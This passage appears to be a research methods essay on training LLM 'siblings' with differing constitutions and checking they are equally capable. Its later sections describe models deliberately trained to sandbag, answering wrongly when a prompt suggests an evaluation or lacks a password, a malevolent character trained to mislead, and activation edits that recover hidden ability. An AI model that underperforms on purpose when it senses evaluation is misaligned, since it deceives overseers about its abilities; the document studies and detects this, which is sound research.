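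It therefore makes sense to look first for a single step at which both siblings are strong enough and the gap between them is acceptably small. Such a step may well exist, because much of the gain can come early. The researcher could also keep the training equal and weaken the stronger sibling by multiplying its adapter's weights by a number below 1, although this could change more than its values. If neither works, the researcher can run the influence experiment twice, once with the siblings matched for strength and once matched for steps. A result that appears in both versions is unlikely to come from either mismatch.

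### The neutral sibling

A neutral sibling goes through the same training procedure as the others, but its specification has no value content. Comparing it with the base model shows the effect of the procedure, and comparing it with the other siblings shows the added effect of their values.

If the training procedure affects both siblings in the same way, the effect cancels out when their values are compared, but it could still distort an experiment on influence. For example, if character training made every model more stubborn, neither sibling would persuade the other, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that their values have no influence.

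There is some evidence that character training affects a model's behavior regardless of the values it teaches. One project took all eleven characters of Maiya and colleagues and fine-tuned each on harmful advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports. Giuseppe Birardi, a safety researcher who worked on the project, reports that character training made models more resistant to becoming misaligned. After the harmful fine-tuning, the ordinary Qwen 2.5 7B gave seriously misaligned answers to unrelated questions 7.0% of the time, compared with between 4.4% and 6.0% for the eleven characters. Even the mathematical and malevolent characters did better than the ordinary model, which suggests that the protection came from the training procedure and not from good values.

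The evidence is weaker than eleven results in the same direction would suggest, because all eleven are comparisons with the same ordinary model. Each rate is based on 1,200 answers, so that model's 7.0% is 84 answers. If that number was high by chance, every character would appear to lower the rate. A single judge model also scored the answers, and it may have missed some of the malice in the malevolent character's answers.

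On Llama 3.1 8B, most characters were again protective, but the sarcastic one, which had been protective on Qwen, was not. After harmful fine-tuning, its average alignment score was 65.9 out of 100, compared with 85.0 for the ordinary Llama. The effect of the procedure can therefore depend on both the character and the base model, so a neutral sibling trained from one base can't replace one trained from another.

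Birardi proposed a neutral constitution to separate the effects of the training procedure from those of the values. It would contain traits such as "I respond to questions when asked", paired with varied everyday prompts, and a model would be trained on it in the same two stages. He also proposed fine-tuning an adapter on varied data without a constitution, to test whether extra training of any kind makes a model harder to change. These controls were still being planned in March 2026, and no test of the neutral constitution appears to have been published since.

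Khursheed and colleagues came closest. After character training, they used reinforcement learning to reward their models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. Halfway through, the character-trained models gave harmful answers to 60% of them and the original gpt-oss-20b to 82%, though by the end the rates were about the same. A model whose constitution lacked the rule against harm resisted this training about as much as the others. So the delay didn't depend on that rule, but the constitution was neutral only about harm, and the model had still learned its rules about honesty and not gaming evaluations.

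Other studies leave the same question open. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) found that, under harmful fine-tuning, a model trained towards beneficial traits lost 0.26 points less on broad measures of alignment than the model it started from. But the starting model had undergone less reinforcement learning, and the paper acknowledges that heavy training might entrench a model's behaviour, whatever that behaviour is.

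A neutral sibling is hard to build with Open Character Training, because the model would pick up some of the teacher's habits and values even if the constitution were neutral. It is still useful if the other siblings have the same teacher, because it shows what they all inherit. With mirrored preference pairs, a researcher could build a neutral sibling by picking the preferred answer in each pair at random. This keeps the text and the number of training steps the same while favouring neither value overall.

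### Reading value conflicts inside the model

All of these tests are based on text, so they may not distinguish a change in values from a change in wording. Another approach is to examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In *Constitutional Value Potentials*, Che and Wu (2026) tried to use activations to predict which of two conflicting values a model's answer would favour.

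Five instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Mistral and Phi families answered requests written to set two values against each other. For example, a request for help removing a wasp nest without a professional sets helpfulness against harmlessness. A judge model scored from 0 to 100 how well each answer preserved each value, and the outcome to predict was the difference between the two scores.

For each pair of values, Che and Wu found the direction in the activations that best predicted the outcome. They then looked for a single axis that these directions had in common and gave each of ten values a number on it, called a loading. The prediction for a new answer is

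(loading of value 1 − loading of value 2) × (position of the activations on the axis)

A positive result means the answer should favour the first value. Because each value has its own loading, the method can use loadings learned from other conflicts to make predictions for a new pair of values, such as honesty and privacy.

Che and Wu measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that the method ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1. On value pairs left out of the fitting, the method's average score was between 0.69 and 0.81 for each of the five models. When fitted with examples from the pair being tested, the method could predict the outcome before the model wrote anything, and it scored 0.79 to 0.88 on three value pairs. A simple classifier that saw only the text of the request and the instructions about which value to put first scored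 0.68 to 0.70.

The activations seem to affect the answers as well as predict them. When Che and Wu pushed Qwen 2.5 7B's activations one way and then the other along directions built for eight pairs of values, the judge's scores changed by 42.8 points on average. Pushing along random directions changed them by 3.2 points.

The most relevant result for siblings is on requests that give no instruction about priorities, because siblings are supposed to carry their priorities in their weights. On these requests, the method scored 0.73 to 0.79 before the answer began, while the text classifier did no better than chance. A researcher could give both siblings the same conflict prompts and check whether their activations indicate different values before either starts writing. Once the full answer was available, the text classifier did nearly as well as the method in some settings, so the method is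 less useful to someone who already has the siblings' answers.

Che and Wu didn't compare models with different values. Fine-tuning might move the axis, and a reading fitted on the base model would then be wrong for one or both siblings. The researcher would need to check the reading's accuracy on each sibling separately. The reading's labels also come from a judge model, so the reading will reproduce that judge's mistakes.

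The method works best when one of the two values is helpfulness or autonomy. It works less well when both values protect someone, as honesty, privacy, fairness and wellbeing do. When only one of the fitted pairs involved privacy, the method ranked honesty and fairness incorrectly relative to privacy. Pushing the activations also had little effect on the conflict between honesty and wellbeing, which is close to the contrast between a candid sibling model and a kind one.

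## Telling lost capability from unwillingness to answer well

When one sibling model scores lower than the other on a test, it may have lost some of its ability, or it may still have the ability and not use it. If training has damaged what the model knows, the researcher needs to train it more gently. But gentler training would only weaken the model's values, so if those values are why it answers badly, the researcher needs a different constitution.

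### Capability and propensity

Whereas capability is what a model can do when it tries, propensity is what it tends to do by default, including whether it tries to do the task well. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give each its own formula. For capability they use a standard one from educational testing:

P(success) = *σ*(*a*(*θ* − *b*))

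Here *θ* is the model's capability, *b* is the difficulty of the question, *a* sets how sharply the chance of success depends on the gap between *θ* and *b*, and *σ* is the logistic function from the DPO loss. A model whose capability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, and the chance of success always rises with capability.

With a propensity, a model can fail by having too much or too little. Suppose a model must choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, at $15. A very cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one tries for the $500, however good they are at multiplication. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

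P(success) = *A* × *σ*(*a*(*θ* − *b*ₗ)) × *σ*(*a*(*b*ᵤ − *θ*))

In this formula, *θ* is the strength of the propensity, *b*ₗ and *b*ᵤ are the ends of the range in which the model does well, and *A* scales the curve so that it peaks at 1.

A benchmark score reflects both a model's abilities and its propensities. The researchers trained a classifier to predict which questions a model would answer correctly from the abilities each question demands, then added the propensities. On six existing tests, including law-school and civil-service exams, this raised the AUROC by an average of 0.019 when the classifier had never seen the test. The improvement is small, but these tests were not designed to involve a propensity, and the models were not trained to answer badly.

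### The loving and malevolent models

Maiya and colleagues trained a model to answer badly. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on five benchmarks for their loving and malevolent characters and for the instruction-tuned models they started from.

| Model | TruthfulQA | WinoGrande | HellaSwag | ARC Challenge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 45.9 | 72.6 | 60.8 | 59.2 | 67.4 |
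| Llama, loving | 45.4 | 71.6 | 58.6 | 58.4 | 65.3 |
| Llama, malevolent | 34.1 | 68.8 | 56.7 | 41.9 | 53.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, original | 54.7 | 59.5 | 59.2 | 59.0 | 74.1 |
| Qwen, loving | 47.4 | 70.0 | 59.3 | 60.5 | 74.4 |
| Qwen, malevolent | 35.6 | 67.2 | 58.2 | 52.7 | 73.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B, original | 43.9 | 61.2 | 50.1 | 59.0 | 60.6 |
| Gemma, loving | 46.6 | 64.6 | 55.4 | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Gemma, malevolent | 35.8 | 61.8 | 53.8 | 49.3 | 56.8 |

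TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and ARC Challenge contains hard school science questions. WinoGrande tests whether a model can work out which person or thing a sentence refers to. HellaSwag tests whether it can pick the most plausible continuation of a short passage.

On Llama, the malevolent model scores 11.4 points below the loving one on MMLU and 16.5 points below it on ARC Challenge. Maiya and colleagues suggest that this may be by design, because giving misleading information is part of the malevolent constitution and the losses are largest on tests of factual knowledge. Alternatively, training on subtly wrong answers may have damaged the model's knowledge or its skill in using it, and damaged knowledge would also lower scores most on factual tests.

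The MMLU scores fit both explanations. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest scores *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. The loving Llama's 65.3% implies that it knows about 54% of the answers. The malevolent Llama's 53.9% could mean that it knows only 39%, or that it still knows 54% but picks a wrong option on about a fifth of the questions it knows.

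The Qwen results make lost capability look less likely, at least for that base model. The malevolent Qwen nearly matches the loving one on MMLU, which includes university-level science, so it has probably not forgotten the school science that ARC Challenge tests. Yet it scores 7.8 points lower there. The scoring method might explain the gap. The evaluation compared the probabilities the models gave to the options instead of having them write answers. Evaluators commonly compare answer letters on MMLU but the full text of each option on ARC Challenge. If that happened here, a model trained to write plausible falsehoods could favour false answers written out in full while still picking the right letters.

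The malevolent model may also have lost some capability. For all three base models, it scores 2.8 points below the loving one on WinoGrande and 1.1 to 1.9 points below it on HellaSwag, even though these tests contain few facts to misstate. Some of these small gaps could be due to chance, and a general habit of favouring wrong options would also produce them.

Character training also raised Qwen's WinoGrande score, from 59.5 to 70.0 for the loving model and 67.2 for the malevolent one. The training probably changed how Qwen responds to the test's format rather than teaching it much about what words refer to, so the original score probably understated Qwen's ability. Comparing the siblings with each other is therefore better than comparing each with its base.

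The flourishing and loving characters are much better matched. Their scores differ by at most 2.5 points on every benchmark for each of the three base models.

### A model that may be answering too quickly

Fine-tuning can lower a score drastically without any change in values. Qwen3-1.7B-Longevity is a version of Qwen3-1.7B tuned on data about the biology of ageing. Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, gave both models the same questions with Qwen's optional reasoning stage switched off. The tuned model scored 63.1% on multiple-choice questions about ageing, against the original's 21.7%. But on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 6.6% against the original's 70.0%. Answering "2" to every problem would have scored 3.4%. The tuned model also did worse on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, scoring 22.0% against 38.4%.

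Unreadable answers don't explain the low mathematics score. In another run, the tuned model gave a readable answer to 99.2% of the problems when reasoning was switched on, but its score stayed at about 7% in every setting.

But the longevity model may still be able to do the arithmetic. It usually answers within 64 tokens even when it has room to reason, so it may be giving answers without working them out. With reasoning off, the larger Qwen3-14B averaged about 24 tokens per GSM8K answer and scored 21.1%, but it scored 93.4% when it had up to 512 tokens to reason before answering. A sibling that learns to write short answers could score lower in mathematics for the same reason. Showing the longevity model a few worked solutions, or starting its answer with the first step of one, would help show whether it has lost the skill or is only in the habit of answering at once.

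### Tests that leave the weights unchanged

A researcher should give every test to both siblings and measure how much the gap between their scores narrows. If few-shot examples raise both scores by ten points, the gap is the same size and still unexplained.

One test is to compare the siblings on tasks where their values don't affect the answer. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues distinguish these from tasks that call for a neutral attitude. A question that a model gets right only by being unbiased still tests its bias, while sorting a list of words or copying a number from a table doesn't. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) offers further rubrics and test items for propensities that could help a researcher screen benchmark questions for value content. If the malevolent sibling matches the loving one on tasks that don't depend on values but not on factual questions, its general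 skills are probably intact, though it may have lost some facts.

A malevolent sibling might try to mislead someone even when asked to sort a list, so a researcher could also measure how well each sibling predicts the next token of ordinary encyclopaedia articles, where there is no user to deceive. If one sibling predicts names and dates much worse than the other, it is more likely that it has lost capability and isn't just unwilling to answer well.

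Few-shot examples are solved questions placed before the one being tested. Because their answers are correct, they may override a model's tendency to give wrong ones. Maiya and colleagues used five examples on MMLU and 25 on ARC Challenge, and large gaps remained on Llama. This is some evidence against a shallow unwillingness to answer well, but a deeply trained character might persist despite the examples. Running the same test with 0, 5 and 25 examples would show whether the gap shrinks as examples are added.

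The researcher can also tell the model to answer correctly, or give it a reason to, such as a statement that only correct answers will further its aims. If the malevolent sibling alone then recovered much of its lost score, that would be good evidence that it still had the knowledge. If its score did not recover, that would show little, because the prompt may have failed to change its behaviour. When Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used system prompts to push twelve models towards various propensities, most followed closely, but a few barely responded to some of the prompts. Models trained to have a character may be especially resistant, since those of Maiya and colleagues often stayed in character when told to stop role-playing.

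A score far below chance can be evidence of knowledge. On four-option questions, a model that knows nothing should get about 25% right. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, used reinforcement learning to make a small Qwen model answer wrongly whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation. It scored 85% without such a cue and 4% with one. It could hardly have avoided the right answers so consistently without knowing something about which they were. The malevolent Llama's 53.9% on MMLU is well above chance, so it offers no such evidence. But the researcher could ask both siblings for a wrong answer to every question. If they avoid the right option equally often, they probably know about the same amount.

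### Looking for the knowledge inside the model

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. If a probe can tell true statements from false ones equally well in both siblings, both probably contain the relevant information. The probe might learn some facts from its training examples, so the test statements should cover different subjects from those examples. The probe also can't show that a sibling can use the information in an argument.

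A stronger test is to change the activations and check whether the answers improve. Researchers have developed such methods to detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes sandbagging from ordinary failure and from refusing for safety reasons. A malevolent sibling may be trying to mislead a user rather than an evaluator, but in both cases the model has knowledge that its answers don't show.

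Le and colleagues tested their method on models whose hidden ability they could verify. They trained eleven models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters to answer science questions correctly only when the prompt contained a password. They then found the direction in the activations that best separated the password state from the locked state. At a few layers, they replaced the activations *h* with

*h* − (*h* · *v*)*v* + *t*\**v*

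where *v* is a vector of length 1 in that direction and *t*\* is the average position along it when the password is present. The edit sets the same position for every question, so it can't supply the answers. It recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between locked and unlocked accuracy, about as much as fine-tuning did. Adding random noise to the weights, an earlier method, failed on all eleven.

In one Qwen model, the locked state was at −28 along the direction and the unlocked state was at 68. Accuracy stayed low until the edit had moved the activations about 60% of the way from the locked state to the unlocked one, then rose sharply. A smaller edit would have recovered almost none of the accuracy, and a researcher might have concluded that the model had lost the ability.

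Niyigaba and colleagues studied models that a prompt had encouraged to answer incorrectly. They identified the attention heads (parts of the network that combine information from different tokens) whose activity was less coordinated with that of related heads than it was under an honest prompt. In all four models they tested, disabling these heads recovered more accuracy than disabling randomly chosen ones did on average, though the size of the recovery varied. Disabling them lowered accuracy under the honest prompt by at most 1.25 points.

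These methods will probably work less well on siblings. Le and colleagues trained each password lock on only 160 to 240 questions, whereas Open Character Training uses about 14 million tokens. A password-locked model also has an honest state to compare with, which a malevolent sibling may lack. A researcher could try to create one with a prompt, but Le and colleagues found that the direction for prompted sandbagging didn't work on password-locked models. Their method also failed on models with circuit-breaking, a form of training that scrambles the activations behind unwanted answers. A failed edit is therefore only weak evidence of damage, although a successful one is good evidence of hidden knowledge.

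### A brief fine-tune on correct answers

The last test is to fine-tune both siblings on the same small set of correct answers, with the same settings, and retest them on unrelated questions. A few dozen answers about geography can't teach a model much chemistry, so if the malevolent sibling quickly matches the loving one's chemistry score, it probably knew the chemistry already. If both improve but the gap remains, damage is more likely. Fine-tuning worked on all eleven password-locked models, which suggests that this test detects unwillingness reliably, at least when the unwillingness is simple.

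The rise could also come from learning which answers are common. Xu and Chen found this when they used an automated search to improve the prompts for Qwen3-14B on the ageing questions. Accuracy rose from 20.3% to about 54%, but always giving the most common answer to each type of question would have scored 53.9%. On questions about whether a person survived ten years, the model given the improved prompts answered "Yes" at least 94% of the time. Researchers can guard against this by making every answer equally common in both the training and test questions.

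This test may also weaken the values that make the siblings worth comparing. Giving correct answers directly contradicts the malevolent sibling's constitution, so training it to do so partly works against its character. Other values can fade too, as safety and helpfulness did after fine-tuning on school mathematics in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*. If the correct answers are written in the tone of an ordinary assistant, the siblings may also pick up that assistant's manner.

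The researcher should therefore fine-tune copies of the siblings and use the originals in the influence experiment. It also helps to measure how much the copies still differ in values. If the malevolent copy's score recovers only as its malevolence disappears, its values were probably making it answer badly. If the score recovers and the values remain, the copies might make a better pair than the originals.

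Recovering hidden knowledge in a test doesn't make the original siblings matched, since the malevolent one will still give its partner wrong answers.

### Two constitutions, nearly equal scores

In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) trained a pair of models that were less likely to differ in accuracy. They derived two ten-principle constitutions, one from people's preferences between pairs of responses, and the other from those preferences, the reasons people gave for them, and people's general statements about how AI should behave. They then trained a pretrained-only Mistral-7B on each constitution, using critique and revision followed by DPO.

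The model with the broader constitution scored 62.4% on MMLU and the other scored 62.1%, each with a standard error of about 0.4 points. Whether this counts as a match depends on the equivalence margin, but the gap is far smaller than the one between the loving and malevolent Llamas. Neither constitution seems to call for wrong answers, so the scores are also easier to interpret as measures of knowledge.

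The models' values differed clearly. Researchers read their responses to 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The model with the broader constitution made harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of its responses and tried to reduce harm or redirect the user in 75%. The other model did each in 37%. But the two constitutions weren't opposed, because the broader one added ethics and safety while the other was mainly about style and directness.

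Bell and colleagues also used BBQ, a test of social bias. Its questions are about people from different groups, and some don't give enough information to answer. The models scored 42.3% and 42.7% overall. When the information was missing, the correct answer was that it was impossible to tell, and both models gave it less than 8% of the time. BBQ is a poor capability test for siblings because a constitution about fairness ought to change the score. Here the scores also didn't reflect a difference in values that was plain in the models' free responses.

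### Which capabilities to match

A multiple-choice test of knowledge covers only a small part of what a model does in a conversation. To influence a partner, the model may need to persuade, negotiate, predict what the partner thinks, remember earlier messages and follow the rules of the exchange. Some of these skills can be measured almost independently of the model's values.

| Capability | A test with little value content | How values can still affect the score |
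|---|---|---|
| Long-context recall | Ask about neutral details from early in a long transcript. | Hardly at all, unless the sibling tends to mislead. |
| Instruction following | Set rules that a program can check, such as a word limit. | A sibling trained to defer may comply more readily. |
| Modelling a partner | Have the sibling predict another model's next answer from its earlier ones. | It may predict like-minded models more accurately. |
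| Negotiation | Give both sides' payoffs and ask which deals each would accept. | In a real negotiation, a sibling may refuse to bluff or may give points away. |
| Persuasion | Assign a side on a question with no moral content, such as which of two shelf layouts is quicker to use. | It may refuse to exaggerate or to argue for a side it thinks is wrong. |

Recall and instruction following are the easiest abilities to match because a program can score them. For most pairs, these tasks barely involve the values on which the siblings differ, but instruction following is a bad choice when one sibling is deferential and the other is autonomous. To test how well a sibling models its partner, the researcher can pair it with equal numbers of partners holding each set of values.

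In negotiation, it helps to separate the ability to find a good deal from the willingness to push for it. A consequentialist sibling might find the most profitable deal for itself but give up points because its partner gains more from them. Its lower total would then reflect its values rather than a lack of skill.

Persuasion is the ability most directly tied to influence and the hardest to separate from values. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a model that communicates well but has little tendency to manipulate, and so is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks. For a fairer comparison, a researcher could give both siblings the same facts, assign them the same side, and use an unrelated model as the listener. The researcher could also ask each sibling to list the strongest arguments for both sides and have outside judges rate the lists. If the lists are equally good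 but one sibling persuades the listener less often, the gap probably comes from that sibling's values or style.

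## Testing whether two siblings are equally capable

Siblings count as equally capable if the gap between them is smaller than a margin set in advance. Many papers report only that the difference was not statistically significant. That means the data are compatible with a difference of zero, but they may be just as compatible with a difference of ten points.

Suppose one sibling would get 60% of questions right in the long run and the other 50%. If each answered 50 questions, a standard significance test would miss this gap about five times in six. A researcher who took "no significant difference" as proof of a match could therefore find a match by using a short test. Equivalence testing removes this incentive because it assumes that the siblings differ until the data show otherwise, so a short test makes a match harder to show.

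### Two one-sided tests

Let *D* be the true difference between the siblings' accuracies and *δ* the equivalence margin. The two one-sided tests procedure (TOST) tries to reject two hypotheses:

*D* ≤ −*δ* (the first sibling is worse by at least the margin)

*D* ≥ *δ* (the first sibling is better by at least the margin)

If the data reject both, usually at the 5% level, the siblings count as matched. With a large number of questions, this happens when

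(*d* + *δ*) / SE > 1.645 and (*δ* − *d*) / SE > 1.645

Here *d* is the observed difference and SE is its standard error, which measures how much *d* would typically vary from one set of questions to another. Both conditions hold exactly when the 90% interval, *d* ± 1.645 × SE, lies entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than the usual 95% because each of the two tests leaves 5% beyond one end. If the true difference between the siblings is as large as the margin or larger, the chance of wrongly declaring a match is at most about 5%.

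The loving and flourishing versions of Llama 3.1 8B are a good example, because Maiya and colleagues published a standard error with each score. On ARC Challenge, the loving model scored 58.4 ± 1.4 and the flourishing model 56.0 ± 1.5. If we treat the two errors as independent, the standard error of the difference is √(1.4² + 1.5²), or about 2.05. The difference is 2.4 points, so its 90% interval runs from −1.0 to 5.8. The interval includes zero, so the difference isn't significant, but it also extends beyond 5, so the test is too imprecise to establish a match at a margin of ±5 points.

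The same calculation for all five benchmarks gives these results, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Loving minus flourishing | 90% interval | Match at ±2? | Match at ±5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 2.5 | −0.2 to 5.2 | No | No |
| WinoGrande | 0.1 | −2.9 to 3.1 | No | Yes |
| HellaSwag | −0.6 | −1.8 to 0.6 | Yes | Yes |
| ARC Challenge | 2.4 | −1.0 to 5.8 | No | No |
| MMLU | 1.2 | −6.7 to 9.1 | No | No |

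None of the five differences is statistically significant, but only the HellaSwag scores, each with a standard error of 0.5 points, are precise enough to show that the two siblings match to within ±2 points.

The MMLU interval is suspiciously wide. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so each score should have a standard error of about 0.4 points, as Bell and colleagues reported for their models. The published error here is 3.4 points, about what 200 questions would give. The evaluation software may have averaged the errors for MMLU's 57 subjects. With errors of 0.4 points, the interval would run from 0.3 to 2.1, which would count as a match at ±3. So it is worth checking what a published standard error measures before using it.

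### Comparing the siblings question by question

The calculation above wastes information, because both siblings answered the same questions. A question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, so much of the luck in which questions the test happens to include cancels out. To use this, the researcher looks at the questions that only one sibling answers correctly. If *b* is the share that only the first gets right and *c* the share that only the second gets right, then *d* = *b* − *c* and

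SE = √([*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²] / *n*)

where *n* is the number of questions. Two models that scored 58.4% and 56.0% independently of each other would split in this way on about 49% of questions. Siblings with a shared base should split less often. If the loving and flourishing models split on 15% of ARC Challenge's 1,172 questions, the 90% interval would shrink to between 0.5 and 4.3 points. That would be a match at ±5, and the difference would also be statistically significant. If they split on 30%, they would narrowly fail to match.

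Pairing widens the interval only if each sibling tends to fail on questions that the other gets right, which is unlikely for two models with so much in common. Pairing requires the researcher to save each sibling's answer to every question, not just its total score.

The ARC Challenge example shows that a difference can be detectable and still lie within the margin. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) found the same in *NOLLI*, which tested 15 models on logic puzzles such as Sudoku in English and Korean. For the 12 models that scored above 3% overall, the gap between languages ranged from 2.7 points in favour of Korean to 5.0 in favour of English. All 12 passed an equivalence test at ±10 points, a margin chosen in advance. On three types of puzzle, the researchers could also compare answers to the same puzzle in both languages. In that comparison, four models showed nominally significant differences,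 none larger than 4.8 points.

A margin of ±10 points suited that study because its own difficulty levels were set only to within 10 points, but the same margin would be very loose for siblings. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed with 49.5% in English and 44.5% in Korean, and a model that scores 5 points higher than its sibling might well have an advantage in a debate. The right margin for a matched pair depends on the size of the influence the experiment is meant to detect.

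*Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Iyer, Khetharpal and colleagues, 2026) shows how setting an equivalence margin beforehand can prevent overstatement. The models in the study turned 635 written rules for routing customer calls into working instructions for software. GPT-5.3-chat produced valid instructions for 80.6% of the rules with help from a purpose-built compiler, and GPT-5.2 did so for 79.8% without it. The 90% interval for the difference ran from −2.0 to 3.6 points, inside the chosen margin of ±5. Claude Opus 4.6, also without the compiler, scored 84.1%. A conventional paired test found no significant difference between it and GPT-5.3-chat (*p* = 0.067), but the equivalence test failed because the 90% interval, −6.4 to −0.5, extended beyond the margin. Iyer and colleagues note that the pair would have passed at ±7, but they rightly call the result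 near-parity rather than a match, since any two models would pass if researchers could widen the margin after seeing the scores.

These intervals can be too narrow when test items are related, as the rules in their data are. The 635 rules came from templates in seven families, and rules in the same family tend to be easy or hard together. When the researchers allowed for this, the uncertainty in a single model's score rose to between 15 and 25 points in each direction. Comparing models on the same rules removes some of this uncertainty, but the result may still not hold for new kinds of rule. Questions about the same reading passage or school subject also tend to be easy or hard together. For such tests, a researcher can repeatedly draw whole groups of related questions at random, recalculate the difference between the models each time, and use the spread of the results as the interval.

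### How many questions a test needs

Power is the chance that a test will show a match when the siblings really do match. If their true accuracies are equal, the number of questions needed for 80% power is roughly

*n* = *s* × (1.645 + 1.282)² / *δ*²

where *s* is the share of questions that only one sibling answers correctly. The 1.645 comes from the 5% level of each test. The 1.282 allows a 10% chance that the interval will stick out at each end, so the total chance of missing a match is 20%. If *s* is 15% and the margin is ±2 points, the test needs about 3,200 questions. A margin of ±5 needs only about 500, while ±1 needs nearly 13,000. These figures are optimistic, because siblings are rarely exactly equal. If the true difference is 1 point, a margin of ±2 needs about 9,300 questions.

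Many well-known tests have far too few questions to show that two siblings are equally capable. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested whether the wording of the prompt affected eight models' scores on a 77-question American law-school admission test. Even if two prompts produced identical scores, the 90% interval for the difference would extend 7.3 points in each direction if 15% of the answers differed in correctness between prompts. Ku recognised that 77 questions were too few to support a margin of ±2 and ran the equivalence tests only on 1,037 questions from ten earlier exams.

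The 77-question exam also probably produced a false alarm. One small model scored 53.2%, 59.7% and 70.1% with the three prompts, a statistically significant difference. On the larger set, it scored 63.2%, 61.7% and 62.7%. When eight models are each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about one in three if the prompts have no effect. A researcher who relied on the shorter exam might have discarded a well-matched pair of siblings.

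### Tests that can't detect a difference

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed all nine of their comparisons at ±2 in Ku's study, even though it used 1,037 questions, less than a third of 3,200. Both models answered about 98% to 99% of the questions correctly with every prompt, so few answers could be right with one prompt and wrong with another. Two small models that scored around 60% passed none of their comparisons, even though one scored 56.7% with one prompt and 56.6% with another. A test is therefore most likely to show a match when it is too easy for both models, and that is when a match is the weakest evidence that they are equally capable.

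Two models that both score near the top of one test can be far apart on a slightly harder one. When Choi and colleagues asked models to decode ciphers in English, GPT-5.5 scored 95.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 93.0%. In the Korean version, where the model has to break syllables into letters, shift the letters and put the syllables back together, GPT-5.5 scored 93.7% and Claude scored 69.3%. Scores near zero can also hide differences, so the study left the weakest models out of its comparisons between languages.

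*NOLLI* solved this by basing difficulty on a model's actual performance. Choi and colleagues adjusted their puzzle generator until a reference model solved about 75% of the easy puzzles, 50% of the medium ones and 25% of the hard ones. For siblings, the obvious reference model is an instruction-tuned version of their shared base. A generator can also produce thousands of new puzzles, which helps with sample size.

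Some measures miss differences even when scores are not near the ceiling. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (Kim, Zouhar et al., 2026), professional translators scored documents translated from English into Korean. Some documents came from a single translation system, and others mixed sentences or paragraphs from several. The average scores were 86.1 and 86.9 out of 100, equivalent at a margin of ±3. But when raters saw matching passages of each kind and had to say which was the work of one consistent translator, they chose the unmixed passage 87.3% of the time. The translators had scored each segment separately, so their scores didn't capture how well the segments fitted together. Judges who rate siblings' arguments one message at a time could likewise miss a difference in how consistent each sibling is over a long argument.

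To guard against this, the researcher can give the same test to a model known to be somewhat weaker, such as a smaller one from the same series. If the test also shows a match for the weaker model, it is not sensitive enough. The study by Iyer and colleagues included such a comparison, in which the best version of GPT-4.1, their weakest model, scored 8.4 points below GPT-5.2 and would have needed a margin of ±12 to pass.

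### Using several benchmarks

A researcher will usually want the siblings to match on several abilities, and can claim that they match on all of them only if every test passes. Requiring every test to pass doesn't increase the chance of a false match, because siblings that differ on one ability must still pass the test for that ability. But it makes a true match harder to show. If five independent tests each have 80% power, equal siblings will pass all five only 33% of the time. Raising this to 80% requires about 96% power per test, which takes about 5,000 questions per test instead of 3,200 at the same margin and with the same share of split answers.

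A researcher who runs five tests and reports only the ones that passed is more likely to report a false match. If the siblings differ by exactly the margin on all five, the chance that at least one test wrongly shows a match is up to 23%. Choi and colleagues controlled this risk across their 12 models with Holm's correction, which compares the smallest *p*-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Choosing the benchmarks and margins before testing is just as important.

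Averaging the benchmarks into one score avoids these calculations, but it can hide large gaps in opposite directions. In *NOLLI*, Gemma-4-31B averaged 48.3% over 25 tasks and gpt-oss-120b averaged 47.7%. Yet Gemma scored 43.0% on sums in which Korean letters stand for digits, while gpt-oss scored 15.3%. On four tasks involving Korean customs and calendars, gpt-oss scored 42.2% and Gemma 35.2%. If two siblings differed like this, which one had more influence might depend on the subject of the conversation.

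### Separating the effect of values from chance in training

All the intervals so far compare two particular trained models. They show how the gap might change with different questions, but not how it might change if the researcher retrained the siblings with different random seeds.

In *MoE-Sieve*, Manzoni (2026) measured this variation while comparing two ways of adding LoRA adapters to mixture-of-experts models. These models contain many parallel subnetworks, called experts, and send each token through only a few. One version had adapters on every expert, and the other had them only on the busiest quarter. Manzoni trained both versions with eight seeds, for two base models and three tasks.

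On Spider, a test of writing database queries, the full version of OLMoE-1B-7B averaged 39.6%, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points between seeds. With that much variation, two runs of the same recipe would differ by more than 5 points about one time in six. A researcher who trained one consequentialist and one deontological sibling could easily mistake such a gap for an effect of their values. The variation was much smaller elsewhere, such as for the full version of Qwen1.5-MoE on HellaSwag, where the standard deviation was 0.2 points.

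Manzoni calculated the difference between the two versions for each seed, then ran the equivalence test on the eight differences. The interval becomes

average difference ± *t* × (standard deviation of the differences) / √*k*

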